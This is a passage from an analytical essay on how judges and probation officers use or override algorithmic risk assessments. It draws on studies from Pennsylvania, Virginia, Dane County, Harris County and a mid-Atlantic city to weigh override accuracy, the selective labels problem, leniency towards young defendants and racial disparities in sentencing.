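
Brayne and Christin emphasise threats to expertise, Pruss a poor fit between the tool and the court's work, and Esthappan the need to defend decisions in public. These explanations imply different behaviour, so we can compare them with what judges did.

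Fear of losing discretion does not seem to be the main reason judges resisted Pennsylvania's risk assessment tool. The state's sentencing guidelines restrict a judge far more than a label saying "Additional Information", yet most of the judges in Pruss's study said they followed the guidelines. Even the four who were enthusiastic about risk assessment had little use for the tool, and only one of them regularly consulted it. One preferred the more detailed assessment that the county's probation officers already produced, calling it "shinier and faster". The tool was also not used to monitor judges.

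Judges there did care about their standing. One began the interview by saying that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges dislike being told what to do, though they did not think this applied to themselves. The supporters whom DeMichele and colleagues interviewed showed the same concern more politely, recommending the tool to younger colleagues and saying that it confirmed what they themselves had already decided.

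The idea that judges set risk scores aside because they feel their expertise is threatened is more convincing where someone checks how they use the scores. In 2017 Kentucky's supreme court asked for regular reports so that the chief justice could monitor judges' use of risk scores, so a judge there has reason to see the tool as a form of supervision. In Virginia, two-thirds of judges opposed having to give written reasons for refusing an alternative sentence to a low-risk offender, although six in ten thought the rule would lead to more alternative sentences. They may have been protecting their discretion, but those who commented complained about the time, which one put at three to ten minutes a case. A court could find out whether time mattered more than discretion by offering a form with boxes to tick and seeing whether judges still objected.

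Fit explains why the same judge might use one tool and ignore another, and why Esthappan's judges turned to scores when they were short of time and the scores met a need. Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments*. They gave invented cases to 146 court professionals. Participants were less likely to favour release on a promise to return when the defendant had no lawyer, or when the court still used traditional bail. Providing structured guidelines made no difference. Only about a dozen participants were judges, so the study is better evidence about court professionals as a whole than about judges.

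But fit cannot explain what happened to the man with the extended magazine. The score was available on time and relevant to the decision, and his lawyer was interpreting it when the judge cut him off. The need to defend decisions in public better explains cases like his, because it would lead judges to set scores aside for charges that would look bad in the news. In Chicago, judges required bail from 98 per cent of people charged with gun possession, while the tool recommended it in about 5 per cent of those cases.

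Judges who sincerely thought guns were dangerous would do the same, so the Chicago figures fit both explanations. A study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that Esthappan cites helps separate them. It found that judges became more likely to be harsher than the score suggested after a striking event, such as the arrest of another released defendant for a violent crime. That arrest reveals almost nothing about the defendant in court, but it reminds the judge that newspapers can blame judges for releasing someone. It might also make violence seem more likely than it is. If fear of blame is the cause, the effect should be larger for judges whose names appear in the press.

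Judges' concern about the political legitimacy of scores may depend less on elections than on publicity. Judges in Esthappan's Southern and Western counties had to stand for re-election, but this concern seemed stronger in the other two counties, where bail reform was a public controversy. This is weak evidence because there were so few judges in each county.

Pennsylvania's experience is also consistent with this explanation. A judge can justify a lenient sentence by citing a low risk score, but not by citing a form marked "Additional Information." By removing the score, the commission took away the tool's value for defending a decision as well as for predicting risk.

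Each explanation seems to be right about a different part of the process. Whether a judge looks at a score depends largely on whether it comes in a usable form and bears on a decision the judge is actually making. Among scores that meet both conditions, fear of public blame helps explain which ones judges mention and which they set aside. The threat to judges' expertise has the least support as a general explanation, though it probably matters in courts that use the tool to supervise judges.

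### Telling a tempered reading from a decorated decision

When a judge detains someone "despite" a low score, the judge may have started from a low estimate of risk and decided that another fact, such as a weapon, outweighed it. Or the judge may have decided on hearing the charge and mentioned the score only out of courtesy. The transcript could read the same in both cases. The first is a tempered reading of the score, and it differs from the second in that some other score would have changed the decision.

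How often a judge agrees with the tool is a poor guide to how much the judge relies on it. Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 of 100 defendants, and a judge who never looks at the recommendations releases 80 at random. The judge's decisions will match the recommendations in about 68 cases (64 releases and 4 detentions). A judge who ignores the score but reads the criminal record will match them even more often, because the score summarises much of the same record.

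Selective citing does not prove that the score had no influence, either. A judge who had weighed every score carefully would also say that the score guided the decision when following it, and would say "despite" when departing from it.

The reasons that judges give are easier to test. Suppose 80 defendants have the same high score and are otherwise similar, except that 40 have only old convictions and 40 have recent ones. A judge who says that old records inflate scores should release more of the first group. If the judge releases 24 from the first group and 10 from the second, the stated reason is probably real. If the judge releases 17 from each, the judge is citing old records only when they support the decision. The written reason alone is not enough. Judges in Kentucky had to explain in writing why they imposed cash bail, and some wrote only "flight risk" or "danger", which could apply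 to any defendant.

Judges in Chicago required bail in 98 per cent of gun possession cases. Whatever they said in court about the risk score, it can have made almost no difference to whether they required bail, though it could still have affected the amount.

Experiments can show more about whether scores change decisions. In the Utah trial, judges were less harsh on average when they saw the Public Safety Assessment, so it must have changed some decisions. But those judges worked from files, without a hearing or an audience. Pruss cites research from Virginia that found sharp differences in sentences between people whose scores fell near the low-risk cut-off. If those people were otherwise alike, the tool was influencing sentences, even though at least one Virginia judge compared it to a psychic. A court with two equally accurate tools could also randomly choose which tool's score to show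 judges, as the university did with its applicants, and check whether decisions followed the score shown.

Such tests describe a judge or a court over many cases. For a single hearing, the best evidence would be a provisional decision that the judge wrote down before seeing the score. These records would be especially useful for the judges who told DeMichele and colleagues that the tool confirmed their decisions, because they would show whether a judge ever changed a decision that the score did not support. If a judge never did, the pretrial officer did not need to spend time calculating the scores.

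## Whether overriding the score makes decisions more accurate

A judge who takes a score seriously may still override it, which can make the decision better or worse. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of an override that should work. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema this week, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. The formula does not allow for broken legs because they are rare. According to CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, the 1989 review that Manski answered used this case to show how a clinician can beat a formula, but warned that clinicians treat too many cases as exceptions.

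Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions about 100 people, and a clinician reverses 22 of them. Two of the 22 people have an unusual circumstance, such as a broken leg, that makes the formula's prediction wrong. The other 20 only seem exceptional, and the formula is right about 14 of them. The clinician therefore corrects eight predictions and makes 14 correct ones wrong, so the formula alone would have got six more right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where people override it.

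A broken leg clearly justifies overriding a prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because it almost rules out the trip. Few facts about a defendant or a patient are as decisive. A fact that raises someone's risk from 20 to 30 per cent is informative, but it justifies overriding the score only if the cut-off lies between those two figures.

When Meehl reviewed the research in 1954, he found about 20 studies that compared formulas with informal clinical judgement, and the formula did at least as well in every one. In an override, though, the person starts from the formula's answer and changes it only sometimes. Research on probation and prisons tests overrides more directly.

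### When probation officers change the risk level

Federal probation officers in the United States use a tool that adds up 15 items into a score from 0 to 18 and sorts people into four risk levels. An officer who thinks the level is wrong can change it with a supervisor's approval. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers changed the level for 10.6 per cent of them, nearly always upwards.

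About half of these changes followed official policies, mostly one for people convicted of sex offences. The other 13,228 depended on the officer's judgement. The table shows how many of those 13,228 people were arrested again within two years, sorted first by the level the score gave them, then by the level the officer chose.

| Risk level | People the score put there | People officers put there | New arrest, sorted by score | New arrest, sorted by officer's choice |
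|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,851 | 175 | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 4,426 | 5,169 | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 1,919 | 3,731 | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| High | 32 | 4,153 | 18.8% | 21.7% |

Among people whose risk levels officers changed, the original levels better separated those who had new arrests from those who didn't. The AUC for this group fell from 0.67 to 0.63 after the changes. Most of the people officers moved to "low/moderate" came from the low level, and they had new arrests about as rarely as that level would suggest. The loss across the whole caseload must be much smaller, because officers left about nine in ten levels unchanged.

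The officers' reasons for overriding the score suggest why they did not improve on it. The most common reason, given in a quarter of these overrides, was a drug or alcohol problem. The tool already includes substance abuse, so many officers were probably counting it twice.

The policy on sex offences reduced accuracy further. It put 93 per cent of the people it covered at the highest level, and the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The AUC counts two people with the same label as a tie, so it almost has to fall when nearly everyone has the same label. The drop is therefore weak evidence about officers' judgement. The policy may also have aimed to prevent rare and very serious crimes, which would hardly affect a count of all arrests.

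Officers could reply that the people they moved up received closer supervision, which prevented some arrests. Cohen and colleagues answer that the overall arrest rate was 15.0 per cent under both sets of levels, but the rate had to be the same because both sets cover the same people and the same arrests. A better answer comes from an earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments, which Cohen and colleagues cite. People with an override reoffended at about the same rate as others whose scores had given them the same original level. If the officers had been right about the extra risk, closer supervision would have had to cancel it out almost exactly.

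Orton, Hogan and Wormith's *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (2021) also found that overrides generally made predictions of reoffending less accurate. In this study of 40,539 people in Ontario, staff overrode the tool in 15.4 per cent of cases, and 94 per cent of those overrides raised the risk level. Wormith received royalties from a closely related tool, so he had a financial interest in results that favour the score. The paper also gives an example of a good override, similar to Meehl's, in which staff lower the risk level of someone with a high score who is physically incapacitated.

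Overrides do not always measurably reduce accuracy. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, found that the original risk levels predicted reoffending by young people in Ohio better than the levels set by override. But Cohen and colleagues report that in his earlier analysis of 11,008 young people, the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant. Frechette and Lussier (2021), in *Betting Against the Odds*, describe one study in which overrides improved prediction, but staff had overridden the score for only 19 people. In a study of the same tool with 38,689 people, the score had an AUC of 0.74 and the override had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

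The tendency to raise risk levels probably explains only part of the loss of accuracy. Cohen and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which staff lowered the level for 144 people and raised it for 93, and accuracy still fell among the people whose levels they changed.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Probation overrides are fairly easy to check because most people on probation stay in the community whichever risk level an officer chooses, so researchers can see whether they reoffend. But when a judge detains someone against a tool's recommendation, nobody can find out whether the recommendation was right.

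*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company D'Amour advised, which made small loans. The company could see whether a borrower repaid if a loan officer had approved an application that the model would have refused. But when an officer refused an application that the model would have approved, there was no loan, so the company couldn't check whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

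Suppose a court's tool recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge releases 80, of whom 12 are arrested again, and detains the other 20. If none of those 20 would have been arrested again, following the tool would have led to 12 arrests, and every override was a mistake. If all 20 would have been arrested again, following it would have led to 32 arrests, and every override was right.

An estimate of 15 total arrests assumes that the 20 people detained would have behaved like the 80 released. This amounts to assuming that the judge had no useful private information about whom to detain, when we are trying to find out whether the judge had any.

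### Comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A local tool scored each defendant's risk of missing a hearing and of being arrested again, both from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for the roughly 16 per cent of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. Judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

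The city suits such a study because the law there requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest. Judges also usually decide from a written report before the hearing starts, so the researchers could read most of what the judges had read.

A fair comparison must allow for leniency. A judge who releases 95 per cent of defendants will normally release riskier people than one who releases 75 per cent, even if both are equally good at telling who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

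difference = M − A(R),

where R is the share of defendants the judge releases, M is the share of those released who then commit misconduct, and A(R) is the misconduct rate if the court had instead released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers a different cut-off has a difference of zero. A positive difference means that the judge's overrides let out riskier people than the algorithm would have.

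M comes directly from court records. To estimate A(R), the researchers had to know how everyone below a given score would behave if released, including the people whom judges had detained. Judges worked rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment of defendants to judges was close to random. If one judge releases nearly everybody below that score, the outcomes in that judge's cases show how such defendants behave when free. Similar defendants whom stricter judges detained should have had about the same outcomes if released.

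For each cut-off, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released. They drew a line through the points to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released. This gave 14.7 per cent for all defendants and 13.8 per cent for those the algorithm recommended releasing. They used the results from a range of cut-offs to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate. Without the near-random assignment, their data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

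On average, judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. They report the same split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. Almost 70 per cent of judges did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random.

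The comparison with a lottery is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The estimate that 69 per cent did worse than a lottery has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be from about 40 to 97 per cent. The plausible range for the share who did worse than the algorithm is about 78 to 100 per cent.

The averages show how a judge can do worse than a lottery. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct. If the rate would have been 14.7 per cent with everyone released, the detained defendants must have been less risky than the released ones, with a rate of only about 9 per cent. That figure is very rough, and if the true rate for all defendants was one standard error higher, the two groups were almost equally risky. Either way, the judges seem to have had little success in choosing whom to detain. Detention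 still prevented some misconduct, because people in jail can't miss hearings. By these figures, releasing everyone would have raised the total from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants.

The main result depends on the straight line that the researchers used to reach 100 per cent. When they relied on the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best for judges beyond it, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result was similar when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges were probably not just concentrating on the worst crimes.

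### What the better judges did with private information

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to show which ones were in the best 10 per cent. To look for differences, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into those who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm and everyone else, so the second group may include some who were slightly worse. On average, though, the second group's overrides lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points, while the first group's raised it by 3.5. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases also predicted performance in the second half, so the differences were not just luck.

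The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants with similar scores and records. Experience, sex, race, political party and legal training did not predict which group a judge was in. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

To find where the groups differed, the researchers built models that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm also used. If the judges had always followed their group's usual response to those facts, the two groups would have done about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges did better than their predicted decisions, so they must have known something useful that was not among those facts. The weaker judges did worse than their predicted decisions, and would have decided better by following their usual response consistently.

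The written reports suggest that, besides overrating out-of-state addresses, the weaker judges gave too much weight to a missing telephone number and too little to aggravating facts. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money when deciding whether to set bail, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic facts, especially race.

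It was also mainly the weaker judges who became harsher after another defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, the rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people released did not noticeably decrease, although it should have if the judges had become better at recognising danger.

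The better judges may have been better at preventing misconduct as well as predicting it. They were 9.3 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar conditions and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision makes people more likely to appear in court, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if they are only average at identifying risky defendants. Angelova and colleagues treat conditions mainly as a sign of how judges use private information, but their measure cannot fully separate choosing the right people from helping them succeed.

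### A randomised trial in Dane County

The study of 62 judges compares judges who saw a tool with the tool alone, so it can't show what those judges would have done without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared decisions made with and without a tool in 1,891 first hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomized whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money.

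| Tool's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the tool | Judge saw the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Agreement | 70% | 76% |

Judges who never saw the tool's recommendation still made the decision it recommended in 70 per cent of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points, so most of the agreement would have occurred without it. When a judge's decision differed from the recommendation, the recommendation was usually harsher.

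The researchers counted errors by asking how each defendant would have behaved with a signature bond. A judge could make an error by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well, or by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits misconduct. Nobody can observe the first kind of error, but a randomised trial can show whether it became more or less common.

Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the tool, judges give 700 of them a signature bond, and 560 of those behave well. With the tool, they give 720 a signature bond, and 580 behave well. Because the defendants were divided at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. With the tool, 20 more of these people got a signature bond, so about 20 fewer must have faced needless bail. We can estimate this difference without knowing how many people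 faced needless bail in either half.

In Dane County, the tool made no clear difference to either kind of error or to the total number of errors. Judges who saw its recommendations were also no better at knowing when to override them. The data were interim, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but some signs that the tool made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

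The tool never decided a case alone in the trial, but the researchers could estimate a range for how well it would have done. The 195 cases in which the judge was more lenient than the tool can be checked, because those defendants got a signature bond and their behaviour is on record. The 89 cases in which the judge was harsher are uncertain, because the tool may have been right about all of them or none.

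Even allowing for this uncertainty, following the tool alone would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judges imposed. It would also have produced more total errors when the researchers counted violent arrests as the outcome. Llama 3, an older open language model, also chose bail needlessly when the researchers gave it the facts the tool uses and asked it to decide.

Whether the judges did better than the tool depends on how bad needless bail is compared with misconduct. If misconduct means a missed hearing, the results favour the judges for anyone who thinks needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. If it means a violent arrest, needless bail need only be 0.35 times as bad. For someone who considers a violent arrest more than about three times as bad as needless bail, the trial doesn't show which did better. The data didn't clearly favour the tool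 at any weighting the researchers tried.

### Why the two studies point different ways

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city seemed worse than the algorithm, but in Dane County the tool seemed worse than the judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that such comparisons partly depend on the tool being tested. The Dane County tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the mid-Atlantic algorithm recommended detention in about 16 per cent. The decisions also differed, since some people given cash bail in Dane County paid it and went home, and Angelova and colleagues counted such people as released.

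How researchers count errors may matter most. Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm the same release rate as each judge, so they tested only how well it ranked people. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept the tool's own cut-off, so they tested the ranking and the cut-off together. The same tool can do better than judges in one comparison and worse in the other. As an invented example, suppose 20 of 100 defendants would have a new arrest if released without bail.

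| | Cash bail | Needless bail | New arrest without bail | Total errors | Arrest rate without bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 19 | 14 | 33 | 19% |
| Tool at its own cut-off | 40 | 28 | 8 | 36 | 13% |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 16 | 11 | 27 | 15% |

At its original cut-off, the tool makes more errors than the judge. When the cut-off is moved so that the tool recommends bail for 25 people, it makes six fewer errors than the judge. The tool ranks defendants better than the judge does, but its original cut-off was too strict.

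Counting total errors also favours leniency when the event is rare, because always predicting "no" is then almost always right. Only about 5 per cent of the Dane County defendants had a new violent arrest, so the tool's extra errors on that outcome mainly show that it recommended bail too often for such a rare event, and are weak evidence that it ranked people badly.

The two studies also test different things. One tests whether a court would do better to follow the algorithm than to let judges override it, and the other mainly tests whether judges do better with a tool than without one. Both results could occur if judges largely rely on their own judgment, because showing them the tool would then change little, even though following a well-designed tool could still be better. In the later Utah trial, judges who saw the same kind of assessment became less harsh on average, so the null result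 in Dane County may not hold everywhere.

### Whether judges already follow rules of their own

If a judge's decisions follow a simple personal rule, overriding a score may only replace one formula with another. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, 2026) looked for such rules in 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The rules took the form of small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the record. For each magistrate, the researchers used a computer to find every such tree that fitted the decisions nearly as well as the best one.

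For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small decision tree reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions. This figure overstates how well the trees explain the decisions, because it leaves out the cases that none of the good trees could explain. Those cases made up between 2 and 33 per cent of decisions, depending on the magistrate. Magistrates also refused release on a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would also have matched most decisions.

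The differences between magistrates are more informative. When the researchers matched similar cases, magistrates repeated their own earlier decision 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or under, so at most one of them could have been right about young defendants in general.

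The researchers also read the hearing records for a sample of the decisions that no good decision tree could explain. Every one involved a data error, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. If magistrates use private information well, it should show in these cases. But the study had no data on what defendants did afterwards, so we can't tell whether those details justified overriding the score or only seemed to. The mid-Atlantic results suggest that, for most judges, such details would often only seem to justify it.

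### How tightly to limit overrides

The first argument for tightly limiting overrides is that they usually make predictions worse. A court could try to allow them only for judges whose overrides improve accuracy, but it would struggle to identify those judges. Experience is not a guide, and even with thousands of cases, Angelova and colleagues could estimate most individual judges' accuracy only roughly.

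Identifying the better judges would also bring a modest gain. The averages for the two groups imply that these judges handled roughly a fifth of the cases. Stopping all overrides would lower the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, and letting only the better judges override would lower it by about another third of a point.

Other research supports part of this case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75 per cent risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. In simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. But when Rambachan reanalysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges wanted,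 the model was clearly better only in the kinds of cases where judges made systematic mistakes, and replacing every decision with the model's gave an ambiguous result.

One argument for discretion is that people can notice facts no formula can contain, such as that a defendant is in hospital or that the record belongs to another man with the same name. If a rule forbade overrides, decisions would have to follow the score despite these errors. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city also show that private information can improve on an algorithm, even when a court can't easily tell who is using it well. A narrow rule could allow for this by permitting an override only when the judge can name a fact that the score leaves out. It would rule out many of the probation officers' overrides for drug problems, but a judge could still justify an override by citing an out-of-state address.

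Discretion also protects defendants from a badly chosen cut-off. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm recommended releasing about 84 per cent of defendants and the judges released 83 per cent, so banning overrides would have changed who went to jail but hardly how many. In Dane County, judges who did not see the tool set cash bail for 238 of 943 defendants, and following its recommendations would have raised that number to 344. Because the evidence shows that judges rank people poorly, a court that already accepts the tool's cut-off has good reason to limit overrides. Other courts need to move the cut-off first, because until then a judge's override may be the only correction.

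## Overriding the score for reasons other than risk

A judge can accept a risk score as accurate and still reject the recommendation that comes with it. Suppose a 19-year-old thief has a 30 per cent chance of a new felony conviction within three years, and a 45-year-old thief has a 15 per cent chance. A judge who accepts both figures may jail the older man and put the younger one on probation, because she thinks a teenager deserves less blame for the same theft. Sentencing takes account of blame and proportion (how well the punishment fits the offence) as well as the risk of another crime.

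This judge forecast both men's risk correctly, but she freed the riskier man and jailed the safer one. Researchers who compare her decisions with a formula that jails the riskiest people first will conclude that she is bad at forecasting, because they cannot distinguish her from a judge who misjudged both men's risk by studying accuracy alone.

### How Virginia's tool scored the young

The best evidence on such overrides comes from Virginia. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of giving a quarter of nonviolent offenders probation or a short jail term instead of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies the risk tool the state adopted for this purpose in July 2002.

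The tool covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer adds up the points and, if the total is below the cut-off, ticks the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the front sheet. A judge who ignores the tick and follows the ordinary guidelines does not have to explain why.

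In the version of the score that Virginia used until 2013, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added nine. On these two items alone, a 25-year-old who had never been locked up scored higher than a 50-year-old who had been locked up five times. In a draft of the same paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that, among people with the same recommended sentence, those aged 23 or over were 15 percentage points more likely than younger people to get the low-risk label.

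The points are defensible as a forecast, because young people reoffend more. But a judge who sees only the result may not realise how much of it comes from age. Giving Compass, a website for donors, gives an example in its summary of a paper by Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin. In the example, a judge learns that a young woman is "high risk" and knows only that the score is "evidence-based". The judge might take the label as a sign of bad character, when much of it may reflect the woman's youth, which would normally count in her favour.

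### What changed in sentences and in crime

The recommendations did influence sentences. Stevenson and Doleac compared people just above and just below the cut-off, and found no sign that officials had adjusted scores to get people below it. In the draft, those just above it were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. In the online appendix (2023) to the published paper, they report a difference in sentence length of 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of about 11 months.

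Still, judges diverted only 44 per cent of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion, along with 16 per cent of those it did not. (Many of these decisions were partly the prosecutor's, because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the two sides often agree on the sentence.)

The researchers compared how outcomes changed for people who were eligible for the tool and people who were not, across 64,675 cases. The share of eligible people who went to jail or prison rose by one percentage point relative to the others, which could easily have been chance. Since low scorers were getting shorter sentences, high scorers must have been getting longer ones. The tool never recommended harsher sentences, but judges apparently treated an empty box as a recommendation for one.

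If judges had jailed riskier people in place of safer ones, crime should have fallen. Instead, the share of people with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points. This rise could be due to chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.3 points. Measured over the three years after release, the share rose by 1.6 points, which was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the tool did harm, because it was one of many measures the researchers tried and new felony charges showed no such rise.

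Judges also seem to have lost interest in the tool. In the draft, the gap in sentences at the cut-off was widest in the first two years and mostly indistinguishable from zero later. The share of low-risk people whom judges diverted gradually fell from 45–50 per cent to 35–40 per cent by 2017. Perhaps the effect of the training had faded, or judges had tried the tool and found it unhelpful.

### Leniency towards the young

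Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of the disappointing result to judges' treatment of young defendants. The appendix compares people with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Judges were most lenient with those under 23, one of the groups that the tool rated most dangerous, and gave them sentences about 23 per cent shorter than older people's. Women's sentences were about 12 per cent shorter than men's, and unemployed people's were about 7 per cent shorter than employed people's.

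Young defendants still fared worse after the tool was introduced, as their chance of going to jail or prison rose by four to five percentage points relative to that of older defendants. To find out how much judges had softened the tool's effect, the researchers simulated what would have happened if courts had followed it strictly. The published paper reports that there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young.

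The exact results depend on how "strictly" is defined, and the appendix uses four definitions. Average sentences become roughly 12 to 51 per cent shorter under all four, and the share of people incarcerated decreases under three of them. But young people fare worse relative to older people under every definition, by 8 to 16 points.

Two of the definitions show where the harm to young people comes from. In one, courts free everyone with a low score and sentence high scorers as they actually did. A rough calculation from the appendix suggests that the share of young people sent to jail or prison would then have been about 10 percentage points lower, compared with 23 points lower for older people. In the other, courts also give each high scorer the average sentence for people with the same score and recommended sentence. The share of young people incarcerated then rises by about four points.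 So a court could follow every recommendation for diversion without harming the young, as long as it could still show leniency to high scorers.

Judges' leniency towards the young could come from mercy or from a mistaken belief that teenagers are harmless. To check whether judges were correcting a flaw in the tool, Stevenson and Doleac built a second score from more facts, including exact age. Taking this score into account hardly changed the leniency, so judges were not responding to any difference in risk that it measured. This doesn't show what the judges believed. To support the mercy explanation, Stevenson and Doleac cite the long legal tradition of treating youth as a reason for leniency, which includes a separate justice system for juveniles in every state. Their reading is plausible, but confirming it would require asking judges for a forecast and a sentence separately.

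Leniency is also unlikely to be the only reason crime didn't fall. The tool had an AUC of only 0.58, perhaps because it covered people with similar offences and records, and the second score, which used machine learning, reached 0.59. With forecasts this weak, crime might not have fallen by much even if judges had always followed the score. The draft found no evidence that time behind bars made people more likely to offend, which could have been another explanation. People just above the cut-off, who served more time, were eight percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years. But the researchers could not rule out that jail or prison made the high scorers whose sentences grew more likely to offend.

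Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people before trial too. If they are right, some apparent forecasting errors in bail studies are deliberate leniency. Leniency is a less convincing explanation for the results from the mid-Atlantic city, because the law there lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and the weaker judges' reliance on out-of-state addresses does not look lenient.

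### How equal scores can lead to unequal sentences

Judges' discretion helped young defendants in Virginia, but it did not help everyone equally. Black defendants got sentences about 12 per cent longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. The figure barely changed when the researchers also controlled for the second risk score, which used race as a predictor. Unrecorded differences, such as the quality of the defence lawyer or the details of the offence, could account for some of the gap.

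Versions of the study differ on which decisions showed a racial difference. In the draft, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones when the tool had not recommended diversion, with no clear difference when it had. Another version of the abstract, which the AI Incident Database reproduces under the title *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), reports that judges were more likely to follow recommendations for leniency when the defendant was white.

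Such overrides could lead to unfair outcomes even when the score is fair. In an invented example, two groups of 100 defendants have the same distribution of scores, and people with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups. The tool recommends diversion for half of each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion recommended | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, jailed anyway | 20 | 30 |
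| Diversion not recommended | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, diverted anyway | 15 | 5 |
| Total overrides | 35 | 35 |
| Total jailed | 55 | 75 |

If judges had followed the tool, 50 people from each group would have gone to jail. Instead, 55 from one group and 75 from the other did. The inequality appears only when someone counts harsh and lenient overrides separately. An audit of the scores would not reveal it, and neither would a count of all overrides, because judges overrode the tool 35 times in each group.

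This gap does not show that the tool made things worse, because judges may already have been jailing 55 and 75 people before they had it. Something like this seems to have happened in Virginia, where Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable change in racial disparities statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase. In the courts where the tool seemed to have most influence, however, the draft reports that Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants'. The researchers called this a red flag but were reluctant to generalise, since judges who respond to a tool may differ from other judges in other ways.

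The draft also cites early bail research in which racial gaps widened after courts adopted risk tools. The gaps widened largely because some regions used the tools more than others, which could have happened even if judges treated defendants in the same courtroom alike. The overall effect on disparities therefore seems small or uncertain, although a clear gap remains between people with the same score.

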